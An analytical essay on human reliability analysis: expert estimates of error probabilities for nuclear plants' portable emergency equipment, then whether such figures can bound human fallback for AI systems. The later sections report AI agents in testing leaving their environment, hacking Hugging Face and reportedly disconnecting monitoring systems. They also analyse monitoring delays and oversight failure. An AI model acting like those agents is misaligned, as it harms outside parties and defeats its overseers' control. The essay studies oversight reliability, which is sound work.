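How much time the workers had depends on which deadline the analyst chooses. If the deadline was when the pressure reached the containment's design value, they had no time left, because the pressure had already passed that value when the order came. The human error probability (HEP) would then have been 1. But the containment did not burst at that limit, and the workers eventually lowered the pressure. An analyst who chose rupture as the deadline would have had no reliable way to calculate when it would happen.

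### FLEX and the assumption that it would fail

In March 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to prepare to cope indefinitely without permanent sources of electric power. Plants responded with "diverse and flexible coping strategies", or FLEX. The crew first relies on installed equipment such as batteries, then brings in portable pumps and generators stored on site, and later receives more equipment from support centres. A typical generator is about as wide as a queen-sized bed and six feet tall, and is towed on a trailer by a truck.

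Utilities soon wanted credit for this equipment in their PRAs, including for ordinary accidents not caused by a flood or earthquake. However, according to Xing and colleagues, analysts using methods such as SPAR-H assumed that crews could not feasibly haul, connect and run portable equipment, because procedures could describe the work only in general terms. The HEP was therefore 1, and the new pumps made no difference to the calculated risk.

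The HEP of 1 came from a prior judgement that the actions were infeasible, not from SPAR-H's arithmetic. SPAR-H's worst rating for procedures multiplies the base HEP for an action by 50, which gives 0.05. By 2018, plants had shown in validation exercises that their staff could carry out the actions, so an HEP of 1 was clearly too high, but nobody had the failure data to calculate a better one.

### The 2018 expert panel

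The NRC asked six experts, three from its own staff and three from industry, for estimates that it could use as benchmarks for IDHEAS-ECA. They met in five teleconferences and one face-to-face workshop and considered two scenarios.

In the first scenario, one of the plant's two emergency diesel generators is disassembled for maintenance on a sunny day when the outside power supply fails. The other generator could fail at any time, and later does. In the second scenario, a flood disables the outside supply and both generators. People work in the cold and dark, some of them in one to three feet of water, and nobody will relieve them for 8 to 12 hours.

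The experts gave HEPs for five actions: using a portable generator, using a portable pump, refilling a water tank from another source, declaring an extended loss of AC power, and "deep load shed", which means disconnecting equipment so that the batteries last longer. Each expert gave a median and the 1st and 99th percentiles, and the organisers averaged each value across the panel. The table shows the averaged medians, with the averaged percentiles in brackets.

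| Task | Sunny day | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Generator: decide to use it | 0.052 (0.016–0.10) | part of the declaration |
| Generator: transport | 0.057 (0.023–0.27) | 0.14 (0.038–0.52) |
| Generator: connect and start | 0.088 (0.027–0.31) | 0.16 (0.043–0.41) |
| Generator: operate | 0.052 (0.024–0.22) | 0.12 (0.036–0.44) |
| Pump: decide to use it | 0.055 (0.034–0.10) | part of the declaration |
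| Pump: transport | 0.058 (0.016–0.33) | 0.12 (0.023–0.47) |
| Pump: connect | 0.078 (0.019–0.27) | 0.13 (0.036–0.45) |
| Pump: start and operate | 0.050 (0.017–0.21) | 0.14 (0.043–0.44) |
| Tank: decide to refill | 0.057 (0.034–0.11) | 0.060 (0.030–0.091) |
| Tank: refill | 0.046 (0.010–0.28) | 0.14 (0.072–0.36) |
| Declare an extended loss of power | 0.31 (0.046–0.66) | 0.19 (0.089–0.35) |
| Deep load shed | 0.063 (0.011–0.22) | 0.080 (0.025–0.31) |

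Xing and colleagues estimate that these values are about ten times higher than most HEPs for well-trained control room actions. The flood roughly doubles or triples the HEPs for handling the pump and generator and for refilling the tank. It has little effect on the HEP for load shedding, which takes place indoors at permanently installed breakers.

The experts blamed training more than anything else. Plants practised FLEX every two to four years or less often, outside the systematic programme that covers other operator tasks, and some staff had never handled the equipment. Some experts would have lowered their human error probabilities about tenfold if plants had brought FLEX into that programme. Others thought FLEX deserved no credit until plants did so. The panel also worried that the successful validation exercises had used recently trained "A teams", and that crews and equipment might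 be in worse condition after several uneventful years.

The panel declined to estimate HEPs for two further actions, clearing debris and reconnecting equipment after load shedding. It instead recommended a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, which treats every HEP as equally likely. This honestly records the panel's ignorance, but a PRA program will reduce it to a mean of 0.5, which looks like any other estimate.

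### Declaring an extended loss of power

The most error-prone task on a sunny day was deciding whether to declare an extended loss of AC power and start shedding loads. The crew should do this if power has been out for an hour and nobody expects it back within four hours of the failure. Without load shedding, the batteries last only about four hours.

The experts expected crews to hesitate because shedding loads can ruin large equipment by cutting power to its oil pumps, and may also remove the DC power needed to restart a diesel. Crews might also hesitate if someone reports that the diesel is nearly fixed. One expert thought the person in charge would use the whole hour, hoping for better news. The panel considered the decision to shed loads harder than starting bleed and feed, for which crews have clear criteria and long practice.

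The panel acknowledged that crews make the declaration in time in the simulator, so its estimate of 0.31 depends on the belief that they will not do as well in a real event. The experts had some reason to believe this, because after a fire at one plant, crews who knew the conditions for abandoning the control room admitted that none of them would leave unless staying became physically impossible.

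The lower figure for the flood, 0.19, appears to be a mistake. The six medians were 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.29. Leaving out the 0.8 gives 0.19, which may be how the error arose. With the correct average, the sunny day and the flood are almost equally bad. An operator who opens the door and sees the site under water has less reason to expect the power back soon, which could make the decision easier, and four of the experts thought the flood did so. The other two thought it made the decision considerably harder.

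### Disagreement behind the averages

Xing and colleagues write that estimates for the same action varied by up to a factor of ten. The individual medians in their appendix vary much more:

| Task | Lowest median | Highest median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to refill the tank, sunny day | 0.001 | 0.25 | 250 |
| Decide to use the pump, sunny day | 0.001 | 0.22 | 220 |
| Declare an extended loss, flood | 0.01 | 0.8 | 80 |
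| Connect the generator, flood | 0.01 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Deep load shed, sunny day | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Transport the generator, flood | 0.09 | 0.2 | 2 |

The experts disagreed partly because they pictured different scenarios. One gave 0.01 for connecting the pump in the flood, picturing it in a sheltered place, and added that the HEP would be ten times higher, or 0.1, outdoors. Another pictured people "hanging off the rafters" to reach the connection, and gave 0.3. On that reading, their estimates for the same outdoor task differed only about threefold. A precise description would have removed most of the difference, but a general one was hard to avoid because plants store and connect their equipment differently.

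Averaging the percentiles makes the panel look more certain than it was. For the declaration in the flood, the averaged range runs from 0.089 to 0.35. This range should cover 98% of possibilities, yet the best estimates of three of the six experts lie outside it. Combining the experts' full distributions would have kept those views in the result, but the organisers never asked for the shape of each distribution because the experts felt too inexperienced with FLEX to give one. Xing and colleagues call this a "fundamental flaw" in the elicitation.

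The organisers also asked the experts how likely the whole strategy was to fail. The answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 and averaged 0.51, which Xing and colleagues find reassuringly close to the 0.55 they get by combining the four core actions. But if the strategy needs the declaration, the load shed and all three tasks for both the generator and the pump, and failures are independent, the HEPs in the flood column combine to 0.69. With complete dependence, the result is 0.19, the largest single HEP. The average of 0.51 falls between these limits, but they are so far apart that the comparison is a weak check. It is also not an independent one, because the same experts gave both sets of estimates.

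### The time that the panel took for granted

All these HEPs assume that people have enough time. The organisers asked only for Pc, the probability of error, and left Pt, the probability of running out of time, to IDHEAS-ECA's separate calculation. But Xing and colleagues report high uncertainty about how long FLEX actions take, and warn that changes in the available time could greatly affect the HEPs. An analyst who copies a value from the table into a PRA without adding Pt omits the risk of running out of time, which is what went wrong with the vent at Fukushima.

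Suppose that the generator must be running four hours after the blackout and that the median crew needs two hours to transport, connect and start it. If the person in charge uses the full hour before declaring, three hours remain. The two values of σ below are the average for reactor crews responding to an alarm and the wide spread that Chang reported for short control room actions. Neither comes from outdoor work. The flood HEPs for the three generator tasks combine to a Pc of 0.36.

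| Time left for the generator | σ | Pt | Total HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 4 hours | 1.09 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 3 hours | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 3 hours | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

Pt remains substantial in the first two rows even with a margin of 100%, the NRC's criterion for manual actions in a fire. The hour of hesitation raises Pt further. The panel treated a slow declaration as a separate failure, but a declaration made just within the limit counts as a success even though it uses up a quarter of the window.

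Not all the experts kept to the assumption either. One, using SPAR-H, judged that the available time in the sunny-day scenario about equaled the time required. Another credited the extra time the working diesel would provide. Some of the HEPs may therefore already include part of Pt, and adding it again would count the same shortage of time twice.

### The 2019 exercise

A year later, six analysts from the NRC and industry used IDHEAS-ECA itself on FLEX actions. *Applying HRA to FLEX* (Cooper and Franklin, 2020), the second volume of the same work, describes how the team visited two plants, looked at the equipment and talked to the staff, then analysed an earthquake with a total loss of AC power and two sunny-day accidents. The analysts' HEPs mostly agreed within a factor of ten, with a few outliers, and both groups found the results credible.

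The estimated HEPs for FLEX actions were lower than in 2018. The preface to the first volume attributes this to improvements that plants had made to their FLEX programmes since then, including to the training that the panel had criticised. It also describes the new scenarios as more credible and detailed. The first explanation would mean that crews had become better, and the second that analysts had better information. The method and the analysts also changed, so the lower HEPs do not measure how much the plants had improved.

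The scenarios themselves could account for a good deal. Both exercises included a sunny-day power failure with one diesel under repair, but under very different conditions:

| | 2018 panel | 2019 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Portable generators | In a building outside the fence | In position, with only breakers left to close |
| People | Minimum staff, no second checker | An extra control room operator and a designated field operator |
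| Instructions | General, open to judgement | A contingency plan with explicit conditions for starting |
| Preparation | Training every 2 to 4 years | A briefing at every change of shift |
| Batteries | 4 hours | 14 hours or more |

A crew working under the conditions in the right-hand column should do better. The 2019 analysts chose these conditions partly because they thought the plan would not deserve credit in a PRA without them. Their HEP therefore applies to a plant that has prepared for this particular failure, and it would be a mistake to use it for a plant whose generator is still in storage.

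The other sunny-day accident was a loss of feedwater, in which the crew can use a FLEX pump to feed a steam generator before bleed and feed becomes necessary. The last auxiliary pump stops after 60 minutes. The crew enters the relevant procedure at minute 80, and the shift manager decides to use the FLEX pump by minute 98. Setting it up takes an hour, so water flows at minute 158.

The analysts had no heat calculation for this accident, so they assumed that the conditions for bleed and feed would arise some time after minute 158, which guarantees that a crew working at the assumed pace succeeds. A field team that took five minutes longer than planned would be late if the true time were minute 160, but would have nearly an hour to spare if it were minute 220. The analysts evaluated only the decision to use the pump, and this uncertainty also affects how late the shift manager can make that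 decision.

Cooper and Franklin point out that the times from the plants' own validation exercises are not enough for a PRA. Some are too long for a PRA of one reactor because they cover work on two. The plants also measured success against their own planning deadlines, whereas a PRA needs the time until core damage or another serious consequence.

### Blocked roads in the Phoenix method

Modeling the conditions outside explicitly can improve on a single averaged HEP. *Application of Phoenix Human Reliability Analysis Methodology to Model External Operation* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2025) does this for a loss of AC power after an earthquake, in which the plant relies on mobile power supply vehicles. Phoenix maps the possible courses of events in a sequence diagram, uses fault trees to break each failure into its causes, and links those causes to conditions such as an inaccessible road through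 a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network stores the probability of each outcome for every combination of the conditions that influence it.

For example, suppose, with made-up numbers, that a team fails to deliver a vehicle with probability 0.1 on a clear road and 0.6 on a blocked one, and that the earthquake blocks the road with probability 0.3. The overall HEP is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. A plant with two separate routes can change the 0.3 and keep both failure probabilities. The 2018 figures can't be adjusted this way because each HEP includes the expert's guess about the weather and the route, which can't be separated out.

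A blocked road can also delay the vehicle and the pump together. A network can represent this shared cause, so the analyst does not have to pick a general level of dependence, but someone still has to supply values such as the 0.1 and the 0.6. Cheng and colleagues report that environmental factors affect the human error probabilities in their case study. Any sensible model would predict such an effect, and measuring its size would require observing teams in those conditions.

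### Judgement without a track record

One argument for structured judgement is that, without an estimate, the regulator has to treat FLEX as certain to fail or accept whatever a plant claims. The experts had watched drills and audited plants, and they had to defend their numbers to one another. They also listed causes of error that a plant can act on, which is useful even if the HEP is badly wrong. For example, reflective labels on the breakers might cut the load-shedding HEP by a factor of 2 to 10.

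A high HEP estimate also cannot understate the risk by a large factor. If the whole strategy really fails nine times in ten, an estimate of 0.51 is too low by a factor of less than two, while an estimate of 0.001 would be too low by a factor of 900. Estimates for the sunny-day tasks, which are around 0.05, could be too low by a larger factor than 0.51 could, and they are the ones that matter when a plant asks to keep a diesel out of service for longer.

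The objection to the panel's human error probabilities (HEPs) is that there is no set of similar cases from which to count failures. Nobody on the panel knew of a real event in which a plant had used its FLEX strategy. Two of the experts started from SPAR-H's base values, although the NRC had commissioned the panel because methods like SPAR-H could not handle these actions. The panel's HEPs then became benchmarks for IDHEAS-ECA, so if IDHEAS-ECA later gives similar values, the agreement will be weak evidence of how often crews fail.

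The objection is too broad for some of the tasks. The experts received error rates from maintenance at German plants, including 1 in 490 for operating a circuit breaker and 1 in 33 for connecting a cable. If errors on the 18 breakers in the load-shedding task were independent and each had a probability of 1 in 490, the chance of at least one error would be 0.036. The panel's 0.063 for a sunny day is less than twice that, which seems a fair allowance for stress and poor lighting. No such comparison exists for the decision to give up on a diesel that might start in ten minutes, where the panel's HEPs are highest and among the least consistent.

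More data would also be easier to get for these HEPs than for most, because testing values this high takes few trials. Xing and colleagues chose expert judgement partly because plants train on FLEX so rarely that collecting results would take years. But about 20 drills without a failure would set a 95% upper limit of 0.14, and about 51 would lower it to 0.057, the sunny-day value. Many plants could contribute drills, although differences in their equipment would complicate the comparison. Drills in good weather could show whether ordinary shifts can connect a generator two years after their last training, and how long it takes, but they could not test the flood values or a crew's reluctance to declare.

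## Whether these probabilities can bound human fallback for AI systems

Human fallback means that a person takes over from an automated system, or stops it, when it fails. A developer who relies on this for an AI system might claim that the person will fail to intervene with probability at most p, where p comes from an HRA method. If the system needs intervention 50 times a year and p is 0.01, the claim implies at most one uncontrolled failure every two years on average.

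The words "at most" turn the HEP, normally a mean, into an upper bound, which holds only if:

- the handover has a cue, a criterion for success and a deadline;
- the analyst can estimate both the time available and the time required;
- the data behind the HEP cover this kind of task and person;
- any error in the estimate makes it too high;
- the person's failure is independent of the AI's;
- handovers arrive at a rate the person can handle.

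### A cue that came six days late

An HEP usually assumes that the cue arrives. If c is the probability that it reaches the person in time, then:

probability of failure = (1 − c) + c × HEP

If the human error probability (HEP) is 0.001 and the probability of a cue appearing (c) is 0.9, the person fails to respond about 10% of the time, nearly always because no cue appeared. Even training that eliminated the person's errors would hardly reduce this failure rate.

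In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction) when they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The first date below comes from two unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters for The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The other dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August.

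| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 | An agent tries to leave its test environment |
| 11–13 | Agents intrude into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses that it has had a security incident |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were probably responsible |

The alert came six days after the intrusion had ended. It concerned different activity, on OpenAI's own systems, and at the time nothing connected it with Hugging Face. If the required action was to stop the agents before they broke into another company, the cue came after the deadline, and the human error probability (HEP) was 1 however skilled the staff were.

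There had been earlier signs, according to the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But a sign is a cue only if someone has decided beforehand what staff must do when they see it. After the incident, OpenAI began to define which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which suggests that its staff had no clear criterion before. The independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, can't show how staff interpreted the early signs because, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the groups to look only at 7 to 13 July.

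A developer could reply that this was a fault in one company's monitoring, and that OpenAI has since replaced it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first got out and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In a real incident in September, the monitors took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the live internet, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

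So a fast cue is possible. The replay is weaker evidence about c, because it used one recorded incident that OpenAI already understood when it built the system. Whether the fallback worked in the September case also depends on the criterion for success. It had failed before anyone looked if the aim was to keep the model off the internet, but it may have succeeded if the aim was to catch the model during the run, since Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the training run was still under way when the review started.

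### How long the person has

For a reactor, engineers calculate the time available from heat and water flow. Some AI systems allow a similar calculation. For a ship, the time available depends on its speed and its distance from an obstacle. At 10 knots, it covers about 100 metres in 20 seconds. The time a human needs to take over can also be measured. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a study of autonomous ships, cites first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, in which takeovers could be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

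The time available to stop a software agent depends on how fast the agent works and which route it takes, not on a physical process, and both speed and route can change with the next model. A developer can at least add up the time allowed for detection and human response. For its frontier training runs, OpenAI is moving towards automated checks at most 30 minutes apart, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Its August plan also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detection. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If every step took its full allowance, the pause would come after 90 minutes. That would be fast enough for a sequence like July's, which had a gap of more than 30 hours, but too slow for an agent that needs only an hour.

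Analysts can use time estimates to prove failure much more easily than success. Suppose an agent finishes a harmful action in 20 seconds and a person needs at least 60 seconds to stop it. Failure is certain, and the analyst can show this without a curve, multiplier or database, using only a rough lower limit on the person's time and a rough upper limit on the agent's.

Suppose the agent takes 120 seconds and the person's median response time is 60 seconds. With a σ of 0.57, taken from reactor crews because no closer figure is available, 11% of people would still respond too late. With ten minutes available, the same formula puts the probability of a late response at 0.00003, but that doesn't count anyone who reads the alert, decides that the AI is probably right and lets it continue.

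Failure is certain in the 20-second case only if 60 seconds is a minimum. If it were a median, about 3% of people would finish in time according to the lognormal curve, though that end of the curve is not very reliable either.

A design can also give the operator more time to respond. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, an AI model proposes at most one cautious manoeuvre for the interval between the alert and the human override, and the operator can override it at any moment. Adding time in this way is probably a better use of effort than trying to make the operator respond a few seconds faster.

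### Whose errors the data describe

Most of the human error probabilities in nuclear methods apply to licensed crews who work as a team, follow written procedures and practise emergencies in a simulator. The person on call for an AI system may be alone and half asleep, with no procedure for what the agent has just done.

Radziszewski and Sakurahara point out that even within the nuclear industry, the NRC's human performance data come mostly from conventional plants, and the greater automation of advanced reactors can shift errors towards conditions with few data. They searched for studies from 2020 to 2025 that quantified human error for microreactors and found eight. Only one used a formal HRA method, and it used SPAR-H's base values without adjusting them for time, stress or any other factor.

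Across 100 studies on autonomous ships, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) found that researchers commonly identify human errors with system analysis methods such as STPA and HFACS, combined with models of how operators think. STPA identifies commands that would be unsafe in a given situation, and HFACS classifies the human causes of accidents, but neither method estimates how likely an error is.

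Risk analysts now discuss how people work with AI. The programme of IAPSAM's *Probabilistic Safety Assessment and Management Conference* (2026), held in July, included a session on human-AI interaction and teaming, another on automation and human factors, and a plenary talk on using remote assistants to solve edge cases.

The best argument for applying nuclear data to AI oversight is that noticing, understanding and deciding are the same mental functions everywhere. The NRC's own collection already mixes reactor crews with medical residents and students. This argument reasonably supports borrowing the direction of an effect, such as misleading displays making errors more likely, but it only weakly supports borrowing the size of an HEP. The error rate for licensed operators adjusting a control changed more than fortyfold with the choice of simulator, and moving from a reactor to overseeing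 an AI agent is a much bigger change than switching simulators.

New data would be better, and they should be easier to get for AI systems than for reactor accidents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) focuses on how people find and define errors made by computer-use agents, which is roughly the diagnosis part of the task. A developer could also stage alerts for its own on-call staff. If they handled 300 in a year without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a miss would be 0.01.

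But the AI system changes. If the developer replaces the model every three months, each model gets only 75 staged alerts, and the limit for each is 0.04. Pooling the year's results assumes that a new model's failures are no harder to spot than the old one's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. OpenAI evaluates how "monitorable" its models are during training and before deployment, and gives the example of a model that is easier to monitor because it states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. The same reviewer would be less reliable at catching a successor that cheated without stating its intention.

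### Whether the estimate errs high

Analysts often defend a doubtful human error probability by calling it conservative. If it were, the missing data would matter less, because the true probability would be lower than the estimate.

The simulator studies count against this defence, because many predicted error probabilities were too low for the hardest events. Several of those events had misleading indications. A person supervising an AI system may face the same problem, since much of what they know about the situation can come from the system itself.

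An analyst could try to set a cautious bound by raising a method's estimate to allow for its inaccuracy. The errors in Kirwan's test suggested an error factor of about 33. If a method's best estimate of the probability of operator error in a handover is 0.01, and the method is as accurate for AI oversight as it was for Kirwan's tasks, a value of about 0.33 would exceed the true probability 95% of the time. That bound would support only the claim that the person helps more often than not, and most people want more than that from a safeguard.

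### When both fail on the same cases

For fallback, the relevant number is how often the person fails when the AI has already failed. If the two failures are independent, this equals how often the person fails in general.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a person and an AI system can be safer together than either alone, even if the AI is mediocre, provided their errors are only weakly correlated. In its example, a human researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%. If their misses are independent, 6% of hazards get past both. Without independence, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. At 20%, the AI misses every hazard the researcher misses, so it adds no protection.

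Difficulty alone can produce a strong correlation between the AI's failures and the person's. Suppose that 90% of cases are easy, and that the AI and the person each fail on 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each fails on half. Suppose also that their failures are independent among cases of the same difficulty. A developer who tests the person on a random sample of cases will measure a failure rate of 5.9%. But about 85% of the AI's failures occur on hard cases, so the person fails in about 43% of the cases where the AI has failed, about seven times the measured rate.

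The developer can avoid this mistake by testing people only on cases that the AI got wrong. This is good practice and needs no theory of dependence, but it covers only the kinds of failure that the developer has already found.

Human fallback is less reliable if the AI system can interfere with the oversight. An anonymous source in a Reuters article in The Straits Times said that earlier tests of OpenAI's models had produced cases in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. The claim rests on that one source, and OpenAI said that the article contained several inaccuracies, without naming them. The possibility still has no counterpart in a reactor, where a stuck valve may give a false reading but does not then disable the alarm. THERP's levels of dependence do not cover a failed system that removes the cue. If an AI system did this, c in the formula above would be lowest in the cases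 that matter most.

The remedy is to prevent the system from altering the cue. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's September guidelines for training recommend tamper-proof storage for records of what agents did. Independent records and alarms make the independence premise more believable, but people who try to break them are better placed to judge how much more, and HRA can add little to that judgment.

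### Two hundred handovers a year

Nuclear HRA mostly deals with actions that a crew may never have to perform outside training, whereas an AI system might need a person to take over several times a week. Suppose there are 200 handovers a year and each fails independently with the same HEP. The chance of at least one failure that year is 1 − (1 − HEP)²⁰⁰.

| HEP | Average failures a year | Chance of at least one |
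|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 20 | near-certain |

If an AI system hands over to a human operator about 200 times a year, a human error probability (HEP) of 0.01, which is respectable for a reactor crew, makes at least one failure likely each year. To keep the yearly chance of any failure at 5%, the HEP would have to be about 0.00026. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 11,700 handovers without a failure, or 58 years.

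If the failures are not independent, for example because one misunderstanding spoils a whole week of handovers, a year with no failures is more likely, but the years with failures have more of them.

A missed handover does not always cause harm. If only one in a hundred does, an HEP of 0.01 gives about a 2% chance of harm in a year, which may be acceptable. The claim then depends as much on the one-in-a-hundred figure as on the HEP, so the developer needs evidence for both.

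The number of handovers also affects the HEP itself. Suppose one responder needs 30 minutes for each alert and alerts arrive at random, once an hour on average. Queueing theory gives an average wait of 15 minutes before the responder starts on an alert. If alerts arrive at an average of three every two hours, the wait rises to 45 minutes, even though the responder works at the same speed. An HEP calculated for a single alert omits this delay, and THERP's separate values for a second or third event do not cover a steady stream of alerts.

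There is some evidence that people already struggle with the load. Four sources told Reuters that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes can't keep up with the data. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed human review for 39.2% of cases and the second for 29.6%. With 1,000 cases a day and five minutes per review, the first would need about four full-time reviewers and the second about three, so a developer who staffed the first based on the second's review rate would overload the team from the start.

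Automated filters can reduce the load on human reviewers, and OpenAI's monitoring layers partly do this. But each added layer is another point where a genuine problem can be missed. If three layers each passed on 95% of genuine problems, and their misses were independent, about 14% would never reach a person.

### What the law and safety cases require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

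- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These requirements correspond fairly well to the cue, diagnosis and execution in HRA, but Article 14 specifies no response time or probability of failure. One could argue that oversight is not "effective" if nobody can reach the stop button in time, but others would have to decide how much time is enough.

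Omitting a required HEP is defensible, since the same number would make little sense for a recruitment tool and a medical device, and a requirement might only encourage providers to calculate an HEP that passes. Providers could still state the cue, the time available and the measured response time for each handover, which a regulator could check.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers only to enable awareness of automation bias. A reviewer who is aware of the bias can still approve the three hundredth output of the day without reading it. Laux and Ruschemeier also discuss how unevenly the Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). The same division would make a human error probability (HEP) hard to estimate. The provider knows how the system fails, while the deployer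 usually decides how many people are on shift and what else they have to do, so neither has all the inputs.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 adds that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement where the law considers this disproportionate. If each person alone would accept 10% of false matches, two independent people would both accept 1%. Under THERP's formula for high dependence, they would both accept 5.5%. Requiring separate confirmation should reduce dependence, but both people may still be looking at the same two photographs, which could lead them to the same error.

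Developers have started to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. By November, it listed safety cases among its new processes and required a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

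Under the September guidelines, a live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before it leads to harm. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only training, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

A safety case that relies on the person on call has to show that this person will respond correctly. A human error probability (HEP) without trials to support it can't show this, but it can show what the argument depends on. A reviewer who reads "HEP = 0.01, assuming an alert within 30 minutes and one alert at a time" knows which two assumptions to challenge.

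### Comparing designs and setting cautious values

HRA is more useful for comparing two designs. For the alert to the person on call, one design lets the run continue unless the person stops it within 30 minutes. The other pauses the run automatically, and the person decides whether to restart it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the median person needs 20 minutes to decide and 5% decide wrongly however much time they have.

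| Spread of response times (σ) | Person must stop the run | Run pauses by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 1.09 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Nobody knows the right σ for this task, but the automatic pause does better in every row because a late response no longer does any harm. It would do worse only if frequent false alarms led people to restart runs without checking, so that wrong restarts rose from 5% to somewhere between 12% and 39%. A developer can monitor this by staging problems and counting how often people restart the run anyway.

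A timeline can also rule out a handover before anyone has spent money on it. If checks run every 30 minutes, a person can't be the safeguard against something that takes five minutes, so the developer has to prevent it, slow it down or accept it. This comparison needs only rough times, and would be worth making wherever a safety case depends on a person stepping in.

For the handovers that remain, a cautious starting value is 1.0, which assumes the person never helps. This is higher than the screening values in ASEP or SPAR-H, which the NRC found unreliable for screening. Suppose again that 200 handovers occur a year, and that other safeguards prevent harm in 99% of those that fail. If the person never helped, there would be two harmful events a year. A developer who can accept one every ten years needs an HEP of 0.05, which 59 staged handovers without a failure would support, provided they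 resemble the real ones. If the developer can accept only one every thousand years, the HEP must be 0.0005, which would take about 6,000 staged handovers without a failure to support. That developer would do better to strengthen the other safeguards or reduce the number of handovers needed.
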